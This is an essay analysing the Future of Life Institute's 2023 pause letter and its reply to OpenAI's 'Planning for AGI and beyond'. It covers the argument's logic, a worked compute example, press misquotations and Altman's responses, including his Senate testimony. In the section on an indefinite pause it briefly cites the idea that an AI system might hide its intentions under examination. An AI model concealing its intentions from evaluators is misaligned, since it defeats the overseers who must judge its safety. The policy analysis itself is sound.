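# "We agree. That point is now": the 2023 pause letter's reply to OpenAI

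## What OpenAI wrote and what the letter answered

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. GPT-4 was then the newest language model from OpenAI, the company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. More than 30,000 people have signed the letter. Directly before the demand, the Institute quoted a sentence from OpenAI about two safeguards that might become important "at some point" and replied, "We agree. That point is now."

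The OpenAI sentence comes from "Planning for AGI and beyond", a February 2023 blog post by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The post defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". OpenAI's declared mission is to ensure that AGI benefits everyone, and the post explains how the company meant to prepare for it.

The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that has worked since 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from extreme, large-scale risks. According to its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), its staff wrote the letter in consultation with AI experts such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several other nonprofits. The other signatories had no part in the drafting. They included Elon Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and later left it. Musk's foundation was a major donor to the Institute,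 according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

### The order of events

Altman published his post on 24 February 2023 (Bashir, 2023, *Don't "Plan for AGI" Yet*). OpenAI announced GPT-4 eighteen days later, on 14 March. In the announcement, which Willison (2023) excerpted the same day, the company described a model that takes in text and images, answers in text, and matches human performance on various professional and academic tests. OpenAI also said that it had spent six months "iteratively aligning" the model, or repeatedly testing and correcting its behavior. GPT-4 therefore already existed when Altman wrote about reviewing "future systems" before their training, by which he meant its successors.

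Sources give different dates for the letter. The Future of Life Institute's site gives 22 March as the publication date, eight days after the GPT-4 announcement, but the text reached the public about a week after that date. Stein-Perlman (2023), in *FLI open letter*, posted a full copy to a discussion forum with the time stamp 04:04 on 29 March, which is the evening of 28 March in the United States if the forum's clock ran on universal time. DW's *Tech experts call for 6-month pause on AI development* (2023) dates the letter's release to Wednesday, 29 March. Part of the confusion comes from a broken embargo. The Future of Life Institute says someone shared the letter on social media before the staff were ready, and pranksters added false names to the list of signatories. OpenAI's post therefore came 26 days before the letter's official date and a little over a month before its actual appearance.

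### The OpenAI sentence, piece by piece

Altman opened the sentence with "At some point, it may be important", which left open both when the safeguards would matter and whether they would matter at all. He gave no test, such as a level of ability, size of model or kind of accident, for telling when that point had come.

Altman then made two proposals, one of which was "to get independent review before starting to train future systems." Outside experts would examine a planned system before its training run, the long computation that produces the model. With no finished model to test, they would have to judge the planned size of the run, what its developers expect it to produce, and the precautions they have taken. Altman did not say who the reviewers would be or whether a bad review would stop the run.

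The other proposal is that "the most advanced efforts" should agree among themselves to "limit the rate of growth of compute", the computing power used to train new models (hereafter the growth limit). Because this would limit only the speed of growth, training runs would still get bigger every year under most versions of it. Suppose the largest runs were using four times as much compute each year, and the leading developers agreed to at most double it each year. After three years, the largest run would use 8 times as much compute as at the start, instead of 64 times. Altman named no rate. He indicated that the agreement would be among the few leading developers, presumably including OpenAI, and mentioned no law or regulator. The limit would not apply to the compute used to run models that are already trained.

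### The sentences around it

The hedges in the OpenAI sentence stand out more when it is read with the sentence just before it, in which OpenAI calls it important that "efforts like ours submit to independent audits before releasing new systems." That earlier sentence has no "at some point" or "may," and Altman promised more detail later that year. It also concerns a finished model, which auditors can test directly before the public has it. A reader who runs the two sentences together could easily think OpenAI had called outside review before training already important, when it had said that only about audits before release.

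In the next two sentences, Altman called for public standards on when a developer should stop a training run, declare a model safe to release, or withdraw one from use. He also thought it important that major governments "have insight about training runs above a certain scale". The Institute quoted the two measures that OpenAI had put off to an unnamed date. OpenAI endorsed several others in the same paragraph without reservation, including the standards on stopping a training run.

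Early coverage kept OpenAI's future timing but was imprecise about public standards. The Decoder's *OpenAI's CEO says governments should be aware of AI training* reported that independent checks before training and limits on growth "may become necessary" at some point, and that these steps would require public standards. OpenAI's post lists the standards separately and treats them as already important.

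Elsewhere in the post, Altman explained why OpenAI would carry on in the meantime. It wanted to release successively stronger systems and learn from their use, because "a gradual transition to a world with AGI is better than a sudden one". People and institutions would have time to see what was happening and put regulation in place while the stakes were relatively low. He added, again opening with "At some point", that the balance between the benefits and harms of releasing models could shift, and that OpenAI would then "significantly change our plans around continuous deployment".

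The post also contains a stronger sentence about slowing down, which the Institute did not quote. In the part on the long term, Altman wrote that "coordination among AGI efforts to slow down at critical junctures will likely be important", which is firmer than "may be". His reason was that a slower takeoff, meaning a slower climb from the first AGI to far more capable systems, is easier to make safe. He also thought society might need the time to adapt, even if solving the technical problems did not require slowing down. He did not say what makes a juncture critical, but the passage is about AI that can speed up its own development, which suggests a stage well beyond GPT-4.

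Some readers objected to the unspecified date before the Institute did. In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (2023), written before GPT-4 came out, the blogger Scott Alexander compared OpenAI's post to an oil company's promise to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat. He asked whether there is a single, easily noticed point when that happens, whether it is certain to lie in the future, and why not be careful now. Alexander also thought that OpenAI's behavior did not fit the case for gradual release. He argued that a company that wanted society to adapt would release one system, then wait until people had adjusted to it and researchers had learned what they could from it before releasing the next. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in late November, helped Microsoft launch its Bing chatbot in February, and had GPT-4 on the way.

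Alexander tried to reconstruct why a developer might sincerely delay caution. In one version of the argument, careful developers have a lead of perhaps two years over careless ones, which they can use only once. Slowing down now would give safety researchers two more years with fairly harmless chatbots, while slowing down just before dangerous systems arrive would give them two more years with the systems that matter. Alexander doubted this argument because leads in AI had so far vanished within months, and the safety researchers he had talked to already had as much work as they could handle with existing models.

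His remedy was milder than the Institute's. He wanted OpenAI to say in advance what would trigger its promises, and he pointed out that the company had come closer to doing so in its Charter, an earlier statement of principles. There, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-minded rival that was close to building AGI, and gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. Much about that trigger is open to dispute, including who estimates the chance, but it is more definite than anything in the OpenAI sentence.

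### What is known of the draft

Altman circulated a draft of the post before publishing it, and Nate Soares was one of the people who read it. Soares was executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how advanced AI could be made safe. He later published his comments alongside Altman's draft wording and the final wording, leaving out some of the draft at Altman's request.

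None of these comments concerns the OpenAI sentence or the paragraph around it, and Soares printed no draft of either, so they don't show whether Altman's earlier wording was firmer or weaker, or included a date. The comments do cover three related passages. Soares found one, the sentence about changing plans "at some point", too vague to understand and asked Altman to spell it out. Altman added "around continuous deployment", which narrowed down what would change but left the timing open. Another, the sentence about slowing down at critical junctures, went into the final post unaltered.

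The third passage is closest to the later dispute. Altman wrote in his draft that progress on safety and progress on capabilities often have to go together. Soares answered that if capabilities work paused now, there would be many years' worth of safety research to catch up on. In the published post, Altman kept his original claim and added that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress needs to increase. So Altman had seen an argument for the value of a pause before he published, and he moved slightly toward it without taking up the idea of pausing. Soares later signed the pause letter.

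### The reply and the demand that follows it

The OpenAI sentence comes at the end of the letter's second paragraph. Before it, the Future of Life Institute argues that AI laboratories are in an "out-of-control race", that their systems are becoming able to compete with humans at general tasks, and that "unelected tech leaders" should not decide what follows from this. The letter supports the claim about general tasks with a footnote to two papers on GPT-4, both from March 2023. These papers are newer than Altman's post, and citing them is the closest the letter comes to explaining why the point should have arrived within a month of the post.

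The Institute next says that developers should build powerful AI systems "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive" and their risks manageable, and that this confidence must be better founded the larger the possible effects. It then quotes the OpenAI sentence in full. It accepts the two proposals with "We agree" and supplies the date that Altman had left out with "That point is now." The reply also drops OpenAI's "may" and treats the proposals as important already.

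The next paragraph begins with "Therefore", which presents the pause as a consequence of what precedes it, including the reply to OpenAI, although OpenAI had not proposed a pause. The letter calls on all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and gives no end date. It says the pause should be public and verifiable and include "all key actors", and that governments should impose a moratorium if the labs cannot arrange the pause quickly.

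The Future of Life Institute wanted laboratories and independent experts to spend those months writing and implementing shared safety protocols for designing and developing advanced AI, with outside experts auditing and overseeing them. Systems that followed the protocols should be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Research would continue, but it would aim to make existing systems more accurate, interpretable and trustworthy. Developers would meanwhile help policymakers speed up regulation, including new authorities dedicated to AI, tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power, auditing and certification, and liability for harm. The Institute explained the purpose in its newsletter: "Our societies need time to adapt." Altman had given almost the same reason for slowing down at critical junctures.

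Critics asked what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant, since nobody can measure a model's power before it exists. The Future of Life Institute answered on 31 March that most researchers consider the total computation used in training a good proxy, so a pause could apply to training runs above some threshold, though it didn't suggest a figure. It wrote that the pause would affect only a very small number of developers and no products already on the market. It also conceded that the governance measures on its list would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". It mainly hoped that competing companies would use the pause to agree on how to proceed more safely.

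## Does the reply support a six-month pause?

In its reply, the Future of Life Institute tried to draw a demand from something OpenAI had already granted. John Locke described this technique in 1689 as a way "to press a man with consequences drawn from his own principles or concessions", and reported that people already called it *argumentum ad hominem*. Today the phrase usually means an attack on a person. A dictionary of argumentation, in its entry *Ad hominem*, distinguishes such attacks from the older technique, which exposes a conflict among an opponent's own views. David Hitchcock, in *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy*, traces the older sense to 17th-century logic textbooks and to Galileo, who used the term for arguments from premises that the opponent accepts and the arguer does not.

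An argument of this kind can show that an opponent is inconsistent, but not that the conclusion is true, because the opponent may have been wrong to make the concession and can withdraw it. It also works only against whoever conceded. OpenAI's post did not commit Google or any other rival, yet the Institute addressed its demand to all of them. The Institute also went further than Galileo's arguers did, because it adopted OpenAI's premise by writing "We agree". It therefore owed readers reasons for that premise.

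The argument has four steps:

1. OpenAI grants that review before training and a growth limit may be important at some point.
2. That point is now.
3. So both measures are needed now.
4. Therefore all AI labs should stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.

### From "may be" to "is"

The Institute supplied the date missing from OpenAI's sentence but gave no reason for dropping the "may". Replacing "at some point" with "now" gives only the claim that independent review may now be important, which doesn't show that review is needed. That conclusion requires a further claim that OpenAI had not made, so the Institute could not "agree" with it. Going from "important" to "needed" is another small jump, since many things are important without being a condition for going ahead.

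The gap matters for the charge of inconsistency, even though many readers would readily grant these extra claims. A company that thinks a safeguard might matter one day doesn't contradict itself by carrying on without it. But OpenAI should have explained how it would recognize that day. The Institute made this complaint more directly in *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), where its executive director, Anthony Aguirre, said that AI companies acknowledge the potential need for a pause but are "unable or unwilling to say when".

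### Whether the point had come

OpenAI did not say what would show that the point had arrived, so nobody can use its sentence to confirm or refute the letter's claim that the point is "now". The evidence has to come from the Institute's claims that laboratories were in an out-of-control race and that their systems were becoming competitive with humans at general tasks.

The Institute cited no evidence for its claim of a race. Recent events gave the claim some support, since OpenAI had released ChatGPT and GPT-4 within four months of each other. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz added in *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter* (2023) that the company gave GPT-4 plug-ins, which connect the model to other software, less than two weeks after releasing it.

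The claim about human-competitive systems had better support, but whether it showed that the time to pause was "now" depends on which danger is meant. The Institute listed propaganda and lost jobs alongside the loss of control over civilization. Mowshowitz was glad of the letter overall but objected to its mixing these dangers. If the danger is propaganda, the time had plausibly come, because GPT-4 could already write it, but a pause in training its successors would not reduce the existing problem. A pause makes more sense as a precaution against losing control, but there was little evidence that the time for that had come. Mowshowitz himself thought the next model was very unlikely to threaten human survival.

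One argument for acting early does not depend on the next model being dangerous. Scott Alexander, who had already complained about OpenAI's promises for an indefinite future, pointed out that each advance, even a harmless chatbot, brings dangerous systems closer and leaves less time for alignment research, the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend. A year earlier, forecasters on the website Metaculus had expected superintelligence, or AI far beyond human ability, around 2043. By early 2023 they expected it in 2031, which left researchers eight years instead of twenty. Alexander suspected that the forecasters had overreacted, but his argument requires only that the date had moved closer. He also wondered whether a company with money at stake would keep waiting for a final proof of danger that never comes.

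Alexander also set out the opposite case, that a warning has more effect after a visible accident. At some point a stronger AI may do something frightening, such as killing a few people with a drone, and governments and rival laboratories may then find it much easier to cooperate. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist spending the year at OpenAI working on the theory of AI safety, came close to this view in *If AI scaling is to be shut down* (2023). Writing only for himself, he said that one major human tragedy caused by a generative AI model might be enough to make him support a pause. He thus named a possible trigger, which OpenAI had not done, but the tragedy would have to happen first, and Alexander doubted that governments could be relied on to respond well when it did. In *The Pause Letter* (2024), Aguirre compared waiting for obvious danger to braking when a car's front wheels are already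 over a cliff.

According to Mowshowitz's summary, the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner worried that calling for a pause in 2023 was crying wolf and would weaken later alarms. The worry is reasonable, particularly since the Institute had not said what would go wrong, or when, if training continued. If the next model proved harmless, many people would count the letter as a false alarm. But even a correct warning can do harm by coming too soon, so this objection leaves open whether outside review had become important.

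The physicist Jess Riedel drew the opposite lesson from the same uncertainty. As Mowshowitz reports it, Riedel argued that people who want coordination later should start now, even if that is in some sense too early, because once it no longer looks early it will be too late. Mowshowitz agreed, arguing that the biggest barrier to coordination is often that nobody believes the others will take part, and that a short pause would show that they can. He expected the pause to have almost no direct effect on the pace of progress and valued it for the precedent.

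This gives "That point is now" its most defensible meaning. Safeguards that take years to build can be worth starting long before anyone needs them. But Riedel's reasoning does not by itself require a halt. In 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort on tools for deliberately pacing AI development. Mowshowitz stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they were asking for preparation, not for a change of pace at the time. The 2023 signatories could also have asked for preparation.

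### A gate, a slope and a stop

The reply's last step, from OpenAI's two proposals to a pause, is its weakest. With review before training, reviewers examine each planned run, and those that pass go ahead. With a growth limit, training runs keep getting bigger, but more slowly. Both let training continue, while a pause stops it. Someone could accept both proposals in full, agree that they were overdue, and still want next month's training run to start once reviewers had approved it.

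The pause also lacks what made the two proposals useful. It treats every run above the level of GPT-4 alike, however careful the developers are, and it leaves growth unrestricted once it ends. The Institute would have had a better premise if it had instead quoted OpenAI's statement, in the same post, that slowing down at critical junctures would likely be important. It would then have had to argue that March 2023 was such a juncture, but a pause would have followed more directly.

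The two texts also differ in who has to act, with OpenAI's referring to "the most advanced efforts" and the Institute's to "all AI labs". This made little practical difference in the short run, since by Mowshowitz's count at most four places could train anything above GPT-4 within six months. It would have mattered more the longer a pause lasted, as other developers became able to train such systems.

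A pause also raises the question of when to resume. Aaronson asked the signatories when they would ever know that it was safe to resume, or at least that pausing had become riskier than continuing. He also asked why the pause should last six months rather than six weeks or six years. Mowshowitz answered that six weeks is too short to accomplish anything and that nobody would agree to six years. That is a sensible answer about bargaining, but the six-month figure doesn't come from OpenAI's sentence.

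The Institute's standard for new systems was "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, an essay on a discussion forum, argues that developers could not strictly prove safety within six months, because an AI system might hide its intentions even under close examination. A temporary moratorium would then tend to continue by default. Mowshowitz similarly worried that the letter came close to a ban by demanding confidence that a system's effects will be positive. He would have asked for certainty that a new system can be contained and does not threaten humanity's existence, and for public risk assessments before its release.

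The letter's demand for confidence is the premise that does imply a stop. If developers should build powerful systems only once they are confident the effects will be good, and nobody has that confidence, then nobody should build them for now. OpenAI had not granted this premise, so the Institute could not use the quotation to support it. The premise also supports a halt for as long as that confidence is lacking, and gives no reason to choose six months.

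### A worked example

Adding a pause to the earlier invented example shows how it differs from a limit on growth. In that example, the compute used in the largest training run grew fourfold a year without restraint and doubled each year under a growth limit. A pause holds compute at its starting level, set here at 1, for six months, after which it again grows fourfold a year.

| Time from start | Growth limit | Six-month pause | Neither |
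|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.4 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 year | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 years | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| 3 years | 8 | 32 | 64 |

The pause is stricter than the growth limit for exactly one year and looser after that. After two years, it allows twice as much compute as the growth limit, and after three years, four times as much. The crossing date depends on the growth rates. If the limit allowed a threefold increase each year, the pause would stay stricter for about two years and five months. But any fixed pause eventually becomes looser than a growth limit, because compute returns to its full growth rate when the pause ends, while the limit continues to slow it.

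Even this delay would occur only if developers resumed from the level at which they stopped. The demand would not stop them from buying chips, collecting data and improving their methods in the meantime. They could then start their next run at the size it would have had anyway. In the example, compute would jump from 1 to 2 as soon as the pause ended and reach 4 after a year, as though there had been no pause. Mowshowitz expected something like this, as he thought OpenAI could train GPT-5 six months later and have it benefit from almost six more months of progress.

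Some critics feared that the jump itself would be dangerous, since a sudden large increase gives researchers less chance to notice problems along the way. Mowshowitz took that concern seriously for long pauses but not for a six-month one. A growth limit carries the same risk if developers abandon it. After two years in the example, they could move from 4 to 16 at once.

### The best repair

If the effect on compute fades or vanishes, the value of a pause depends on what people build while it lasts. This suggests a better version of the argument. Review before training is needed now, but nobody is in a position to carry it out, so large runs should wait until reviewers exist.

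The missing premise, that no suitable reviewers existed, was nearly true. The closest was the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that had tested whether GPT-4 might pose a threat to humanity. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI released a substantially more capable version than the one ARC had tested. He added that if GPT-4 had been dangerous enough to fail such a test, training it would already have been unsafe. That is a good argument for reviewing a training run before it starts. He still valued ARC's work as practice for later tests.

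The Institute's plan to spend the pause writing shared safety protocols fits the repaired version. Three weeks after the letter's official date, the Institute published *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), a set of recommendations to governments. The forum post *FLI report policymaking in the pause* lists them, beginning with mandatory third-party auditing and regulated access to computing power. These resemble OpenAI's two proposals but rely on governments instead of voluntary agreement. The post's author thought the recommendations pointed in reasonable directions but were "far from shovel-ready".

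The Institute cited the 1975 Asilomar conference as a precedent for stopping work to write rules for it. Scientists had halted experiments with recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different sources, because of possible hazards. At the conference, they and government experts ruled out certain experiments and set rules for the rest. The AI companies were commercial rivals, which makes a voluntary halt harder. The Institute believed that the companies would like a pause but kept going partly because of competitive pressure, and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve that pressure.

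OpenAI's sentence is poor evidence that a pause was right, but decent evidence that the leading developer was open to coordinating with others. Mowshowitz used it against people who called such coordination impossible, but he overstated it by writing that OpenAI expected to need much greater coordination "soon", a word OpenAI had not used.

The repaired argument does not fit a six-month pause well, because the Institute itself admitted that its governance measures would take longer than that. Either the pause lasts until reviewers are ready, which might take years, or it ends without them and the next run goes unreviewed. The words "at least" allow for a longer pause, but the Institute set no condition for ending it. In *Policy ideas for mitigating AI risk* (2023), Thomas Larsen, who worked on AI policy and was not calling for a pause, wrote that a pause would be useful only insofar as people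 used it to set up governance that reduces risk after the pause ends.

Some later proposals link review to a pause. In *Coordinated Pausing*, a developer whose model fails a set of safety evaluations pauses certain work. Other developers learn of the dangerous capability and pause related work too, and they all resume only when they reach agreed safety thresholds. This answers Aaronson's question about resuming. It also reverses the Institute's order, since review comes first and a pause follows only if a model fails.

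### Was the quotation fair?

The Institute quoted OpenAI's sentence in full, including "At some point" and "may", so an attentive reader could see that OpenAI had not committed to a date or a policy. The Institute also left out passages that would have helped its case, including the one about slowing down at critical junctures, so it is hard to accuse it of cherry-picking.

But it also left out OpenAI's case for gradual release in *Planning for AGI and beyond*. OpenAI argued there that experts had mostly been wrong about AI so far, which makes it very difficult to plan "in a vacuum". It also wrote that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. These are reasons to doubt that six months of writing protocols, without a stronger model to study, would be well spent.

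OpenAI and the Institute disagreed about the date and about whether building more powerful systems was a way to learn how to make them safe. Someone who read only the letter could think they disagreed only about the date. The letter quotes OpenAI's sentence fairly, but the "Therefore" that follows makes OpenAI look much closer to supporting a pause than it was.

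## How the press reported the reply and how OpenAI answered in 2023

Reporters who covered the letter differed in how much of its exchange with OpenAI they printed, as a few example stories show. *FLI open letter pause giant AI experiments*, a forum post that reproduces the letter, lists coverage by the New York Times, the BBC, the Washington Post and CNN, among others.

The Guardian's *Elon Musk joins call for pause in creation of giant AI* (2023) quoted the OpenAI sentence in full, followed by the letter's reply, "We agree. That point is now." Editors revised the story about four hours after the first version and kept both quotations. The Guardian credited the OpenAI sentence to Altman, while the letter credits it to the company. Either is fair, since Altman wrote the post on OpenAI's behalf.

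Fortune also printed OpenAI's whole sentence, including both hedges, in a story mainly about Google. In *Google CEO won’t commit to pausing A.I. development after experts warn*, Mollman (2023) then wrote that, according to the letter, "some point" is now. The story omitted only "We agree", the words with which the Future of Life Institute claimed common ground with OpenAI.

An interviewer asked Sundar Pichai, the Google chief executive in that story, why he couldn't simply email his engineers and tell them to stop. Pichai answered that others would not be stopping, and that he saw no effective way to do it "without getting governments involved". A voluntary version of OpenAI's limit on compute growth would face the same difficulty, because it too depends on what rivals do.

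In *Elon Musk and top AI researchers call for pause*, The Verge reported that OpenAI had expressed the "potential need" for independent review of future AI systems to ensure that they meet safety standards, and that the signatories thought the time had come. The word "potential" keeps OpenAI's hedge, but the paraphrase omits the limit on compute growth and the words "before starting to train", so a reader would probably imagine experts testing a finished model. OpenAI had already called that kind of audit important, without putting it off.

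Other outlets left out the exchange. TechCrunch ended its extract from the letter one sentence before the quotation. TIME's *Elon Musk Signs Open Letter Urging AI Labs to Pump the Brakes* (Perrigo, 2023) covered the race between laboratories, the signatories and the demand for a pause, but didn't mention that the letter quotes OpenAI. Wired's *In Sudden Alarm, Tech Doyens Call for a Pause on ChatGPT* didn't mention it either. The omission is defensible in a short news story, but it meant readers didn't learn that OpenAI, the company most affected by the demand, had itself raised the idea of outside review.

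Two articles quoted a different passage of OpenAI's February post from the one in the letter. Axios' *AI's great "pause" debate* and Firth-Butterfield's *AI leaders call for pause in systems training*, a monthly round-up for the World Economic Forum, both quoted Altman's promise that OpenAI would "operate as if these risks are existential". That line is more dramatic than the sentence in the letter, but it contains no proposal or date. Readers learned that OpenAI took the danger seriously, but not that it had named two safeguards and put them off.

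### Misquotations

The worst error was attributing the Institute's words to OpenAI. *Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak, Pinterest Founder Sign Open Letter To Pause Trials* (Gairola, 2023) reported that OpenAI itself had said "that point is now" about outside review before "starting to train future systems". The financial news site Benzinga published the article on 29 March, and the broker Interactive Brokers reposted it.

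Gairola had joined the middle of OpenAI's sentence to the end of the Institute's reply and dropped OpenAI's opening, "At some point, it may be important", which contains both hedges. This turned a remark about a possible future need into an admission that OpenAI already needed outside review before training. If OpenAI had admitted this, it would have contradicted itself by starting any new training run without a review, and the Institute would not have had to argue that the time had come. The merged quotation also makes the two sides appear to agree on timing, their main disagreement.

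The mistake was probably made in haste. In the letter, the reply comes directly after the closing quotation mark, so a hurried reader can easily attribute "That point is now" to OpenAI. The same article also gets OpenAI's founding date wrong, saying that Musk co-founded it in 2018 instead of 2015.

Daily Maverick's *Pause giant AI experiments, Musk and other experts urge*, a South African reprint of the letter, contains a smaller error. Its OpenAI quotation refers to limiting "the rate of growth of computers", but the Future of Life Institute's version has "compute". An editor may have mistaken the unfamiliar noun for a typo. The change matters because compute depends on how many chips a developer uses, how fast they are and how long they run. A developer could double the compute in a training run by running the same machines for 60 days instead of 30. The reprint gives the reply itself correctly.

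Another error came from the Institute. Wired quoted a draft of the letter that asked laboratories to pause systems more powerful than GPT-4, "including the currently-being-trained GPT-5". OpenAI denied that it was training GPT-5, and the final letter does not contain the phrase. On the evening of 29 March, Wired added a note that an earlier draft had contained an error. By then the claim had circulated, and Altman was still citing it to criticize the letter two weeks later.

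### The signature Altman did not give

Perrigo reported that no OpenAI employees had signed the letter as of Tuesday, 28 March, but that Altman's name had "briefly appeared then disappeared" from the list of signatories. The Verge warned readers that some signatures were reportedly jokes and gave Altman's as its example.

The Future of Life Institute did not mention Altman when it explained the false signatures. The timing fits its account, since his name had already been added and removed when TIME published Perrigo's story at 12:01 a.m. New York time on 29 March. A real signature would have been remarkable because it would have meant that OpenAI's chief executive accepted the Institute's date and wanted his company to stop training stronger models.

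Altman did sign a different public statement two months later, as Meyer (2023) reported on 30 May in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*. The statement, a single sentence from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, is about reducing the risk of human extinction from AI and does not ask for a pause.

### OpenAI's answers in March and April

Hannah Wong, a spokesperson for OpenAI, told Wired that the company had spent more than six months working on GPT-4's safety and alignment after training it. She added that OpenAI was not training GPT-5.

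OpenAI did Wong's six months of work between training and release, when it had a finished model to test, whereas the Institute wanted developers to wait six months before starting the next training run. Wong's answer was therefore evidence of care before release, but it did not address review before training. Her statement about GPT-5 implied that a pause would change little at OpenAI at the time, but it didn't dispute that the time for a pause had come.

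Altman told the Wall Street Journal that the letter was "preaching to the choir". He was claiming that OpenAI already shared the Institute's concern about the risks, but he again did not address the claim that the point was "now". Fortune, which had printed the OpenAI sentence, asked the company for comment and had received no reply when its story appeared on 31 March. Firth-Butterfield described a tweet by Altman as an "apparent response" to the letter, and wrote that it essentially summarized the February post. If so, the tweet did not answer the charge that OpenAI's position was out of date.

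Altman said more on 13 April, speaking by video at an event at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He agreed with parts of the letter but thought it missed "technical nuance". Gizmodo's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman Says There’s No Chat GPT-5 to Worry About…Yet* reports that he called the letter "sort of silly" for claiming, in an earlier version, that OpenAI was training GPT-5. He said the company was not training it and "won't for some time". His complaint about the draft was fair, but the final letter did not depend on the claim.

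Altman's other, more substantial objection was that the letter left out things OpenAI was doing "on top of GPT-4" that raised safety issues. Gizmodo gives the example of a plug-in, released in late March, that let the model browse the internet. A pause in training stronger models would not affect such additions. The objection also gave OpenAI's critics an argument, because Altman was conceding that the company's current work had safety problems it still had to address.

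Altman also told the MIT audience that "the safety bar has got to increase" as capabilities become more serious, and that he did not think the letter was the best way to bring this about. The OpenAI sentence describes a safeguard that becomes important at some point, which the Institute could declare had arrived, but a steadily rising bar has no such point. Someone still has to say how high the bar is for the next model and who checks that the model clears it. Altman specified neither, and Gizmodo called his response "something of a non-answer".

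Gizmodo blurred the difference between training and release by reporting that OpenAI had spent over six months *training* GPT-4 before making it public. Wong had described six months of work after training.

Mowshowitz gave the news about GPT-5 more weight. In *AI 8 People Can Do Reasonable Things*, he wrote that OpenAI had decided, for its own reasons, to do "something not entirely unlike a pause", and he hoped that people who had called a pause impossible would take note. Some of his readers were less impressed. One pointed out that about three years had passed between GPT-3 and GPT-4, so a gap before the next training run was to be expected, and that OpenAI had kept improving GPT-3 throughout. The reader also thought a later start would probably make the jump to GPT-5 larger. These objections are strong, since a company that waits because it isn't ready to train its next model hasn't shown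 that it would accept a restraint when it is ready.

### Altman before the Senate

On 16 May 2023, Altman testified before a US Senate subcommittee. The official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), contains his most detailed answer to the letter. Senator Josh Hawley raised the subject, describing the letter as a call for a moratorium "on any further AI development". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had signed the letter and was testifying beside Altman, corrected him, saying that it covered only systems like GPT-5 and supported research on making AI safe and trustworthy.

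Hawley then asked Altman whether he would pause for six months or longer. Altman replied that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to do so in the next six months. On that plan, OpenAI would not start training GPT-5 before mid-November, about seven weeks after the Institute's proposed six-month pause would have ended if it had begun on 29 March. But the Institute wanted a public and verifiable commitment from all the leading developers, and Altman only described his own company's plans. He also did not rule out training another system more powerful than GPT-4.

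Altman then said that "the frame of the letter is wrong". He thought the important things were audits, red teaming (having people attack a system to find its weaknesses) and safety standards "that a model needs to pass before training". Of OpenAI's answers, this came closest to its own February proposal of review before training. It is firmer than that proposal because it omits the qualifiers "may" and "at some point".

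Altman's phrase is also hard to interpret, because an untrained model cannot pass a test. He may have meant checks on the plan for a training run or on the previous model, or he may have meant to say "before deployment". Earlier in the hearing, he had told Senator John Kennedy that a model should have to pass specific tests "before it can be deployed into the world". Directly after the phrase, he said that OpenAI wanted to build on the standards it had used for GPT-4's deployment, which makes a slip of the tongue more likely.

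The first of Altman's two objections to the pause itself was its length. After six months, he asked, "Do we pause for another six?" Aaronson had made much the same objection, which applies to the letter's step from two safeguards to a fixed halt. Altman preferred standards to what he called "a calendar-clock pause".

Altman's second objection was about timing, and here he did deny that the time had come, at least for a pause. He expected that OpenAI would at times find something it did not understand and would "really need to take a pause", but said "we don't see that yet". When Hawley pressed him, he said he saw no reason for OpenAI to fear that training the next model would itself be dangerous.

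With this answer, Altman named a rough trigger for a pause, which he had not done in February. Marcus had told the senators a little earlier that even the makers of current systems "don't entirely understand how they work", so a strict reading of the trigger would already have required a pause. Altman also left it to OpenAI to notice the problem, although the February sentence had proposed independent reviewers.

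Altman told Hawley that he saw no need for a pause yet, and he alluded to the benefits of continuing. He did not mention rivals, so his reasons did not match the Institute's guess that competitive pressure kept the laboratories from pausing.

Nobody in this exchange quoted the OpenAI sentence to Altman, and he did not bring it up. Hawley asked about the demand for a pause, and Altman answered that question. Neither Wong's statement to Wired nor Altman's reported remarks in April addressed the sentence. So OpenAI never said in these answers whether the Institute had used its words fairly, or whether review before training had become important even if a pause had not. The discussion no longer included the growth limit.

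The pause found little support at the hearing. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired it, warned that "the world won't wait". Marcus, who had signed the letter, said he took it "spiritually, not literally", and that he would not release systems to very large numbers of people until there was a good case that they were safe. Most of Altman's safeguards also applied before release. Marcus later agreed with Senator Cory Booker that a pause was unrealistic, and said he had signed to draw attention to the problems.

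### Licences, but not yet

Altman's proposals relied on government. In his opening statement, he suggested licensing and testing for the "development and release" of models above a threshold. When Kennedy later asked what rules he would make, Altman proposed a new agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could withdraw licences. He also proposed safety tests before deployment and audits by independent experts.

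These proposals went further than the February post by including licences. The paragraph around the OpenAI sentence, which the research project AI Impacts (2023) includes in its collection of AI companies' policy statements, does not mention them. An agency that licensed development could carry out review before training, and a company could not simply ignore its verdict, as it could under a voluntary arrangement among developers.

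But OpenAI again endorsed a safeguard without setting a date for it. Altman told Senator Mazie Hirono that licensing was meant for the approach to AGI, which might "take a long time", and not for "what these models are capable of today".

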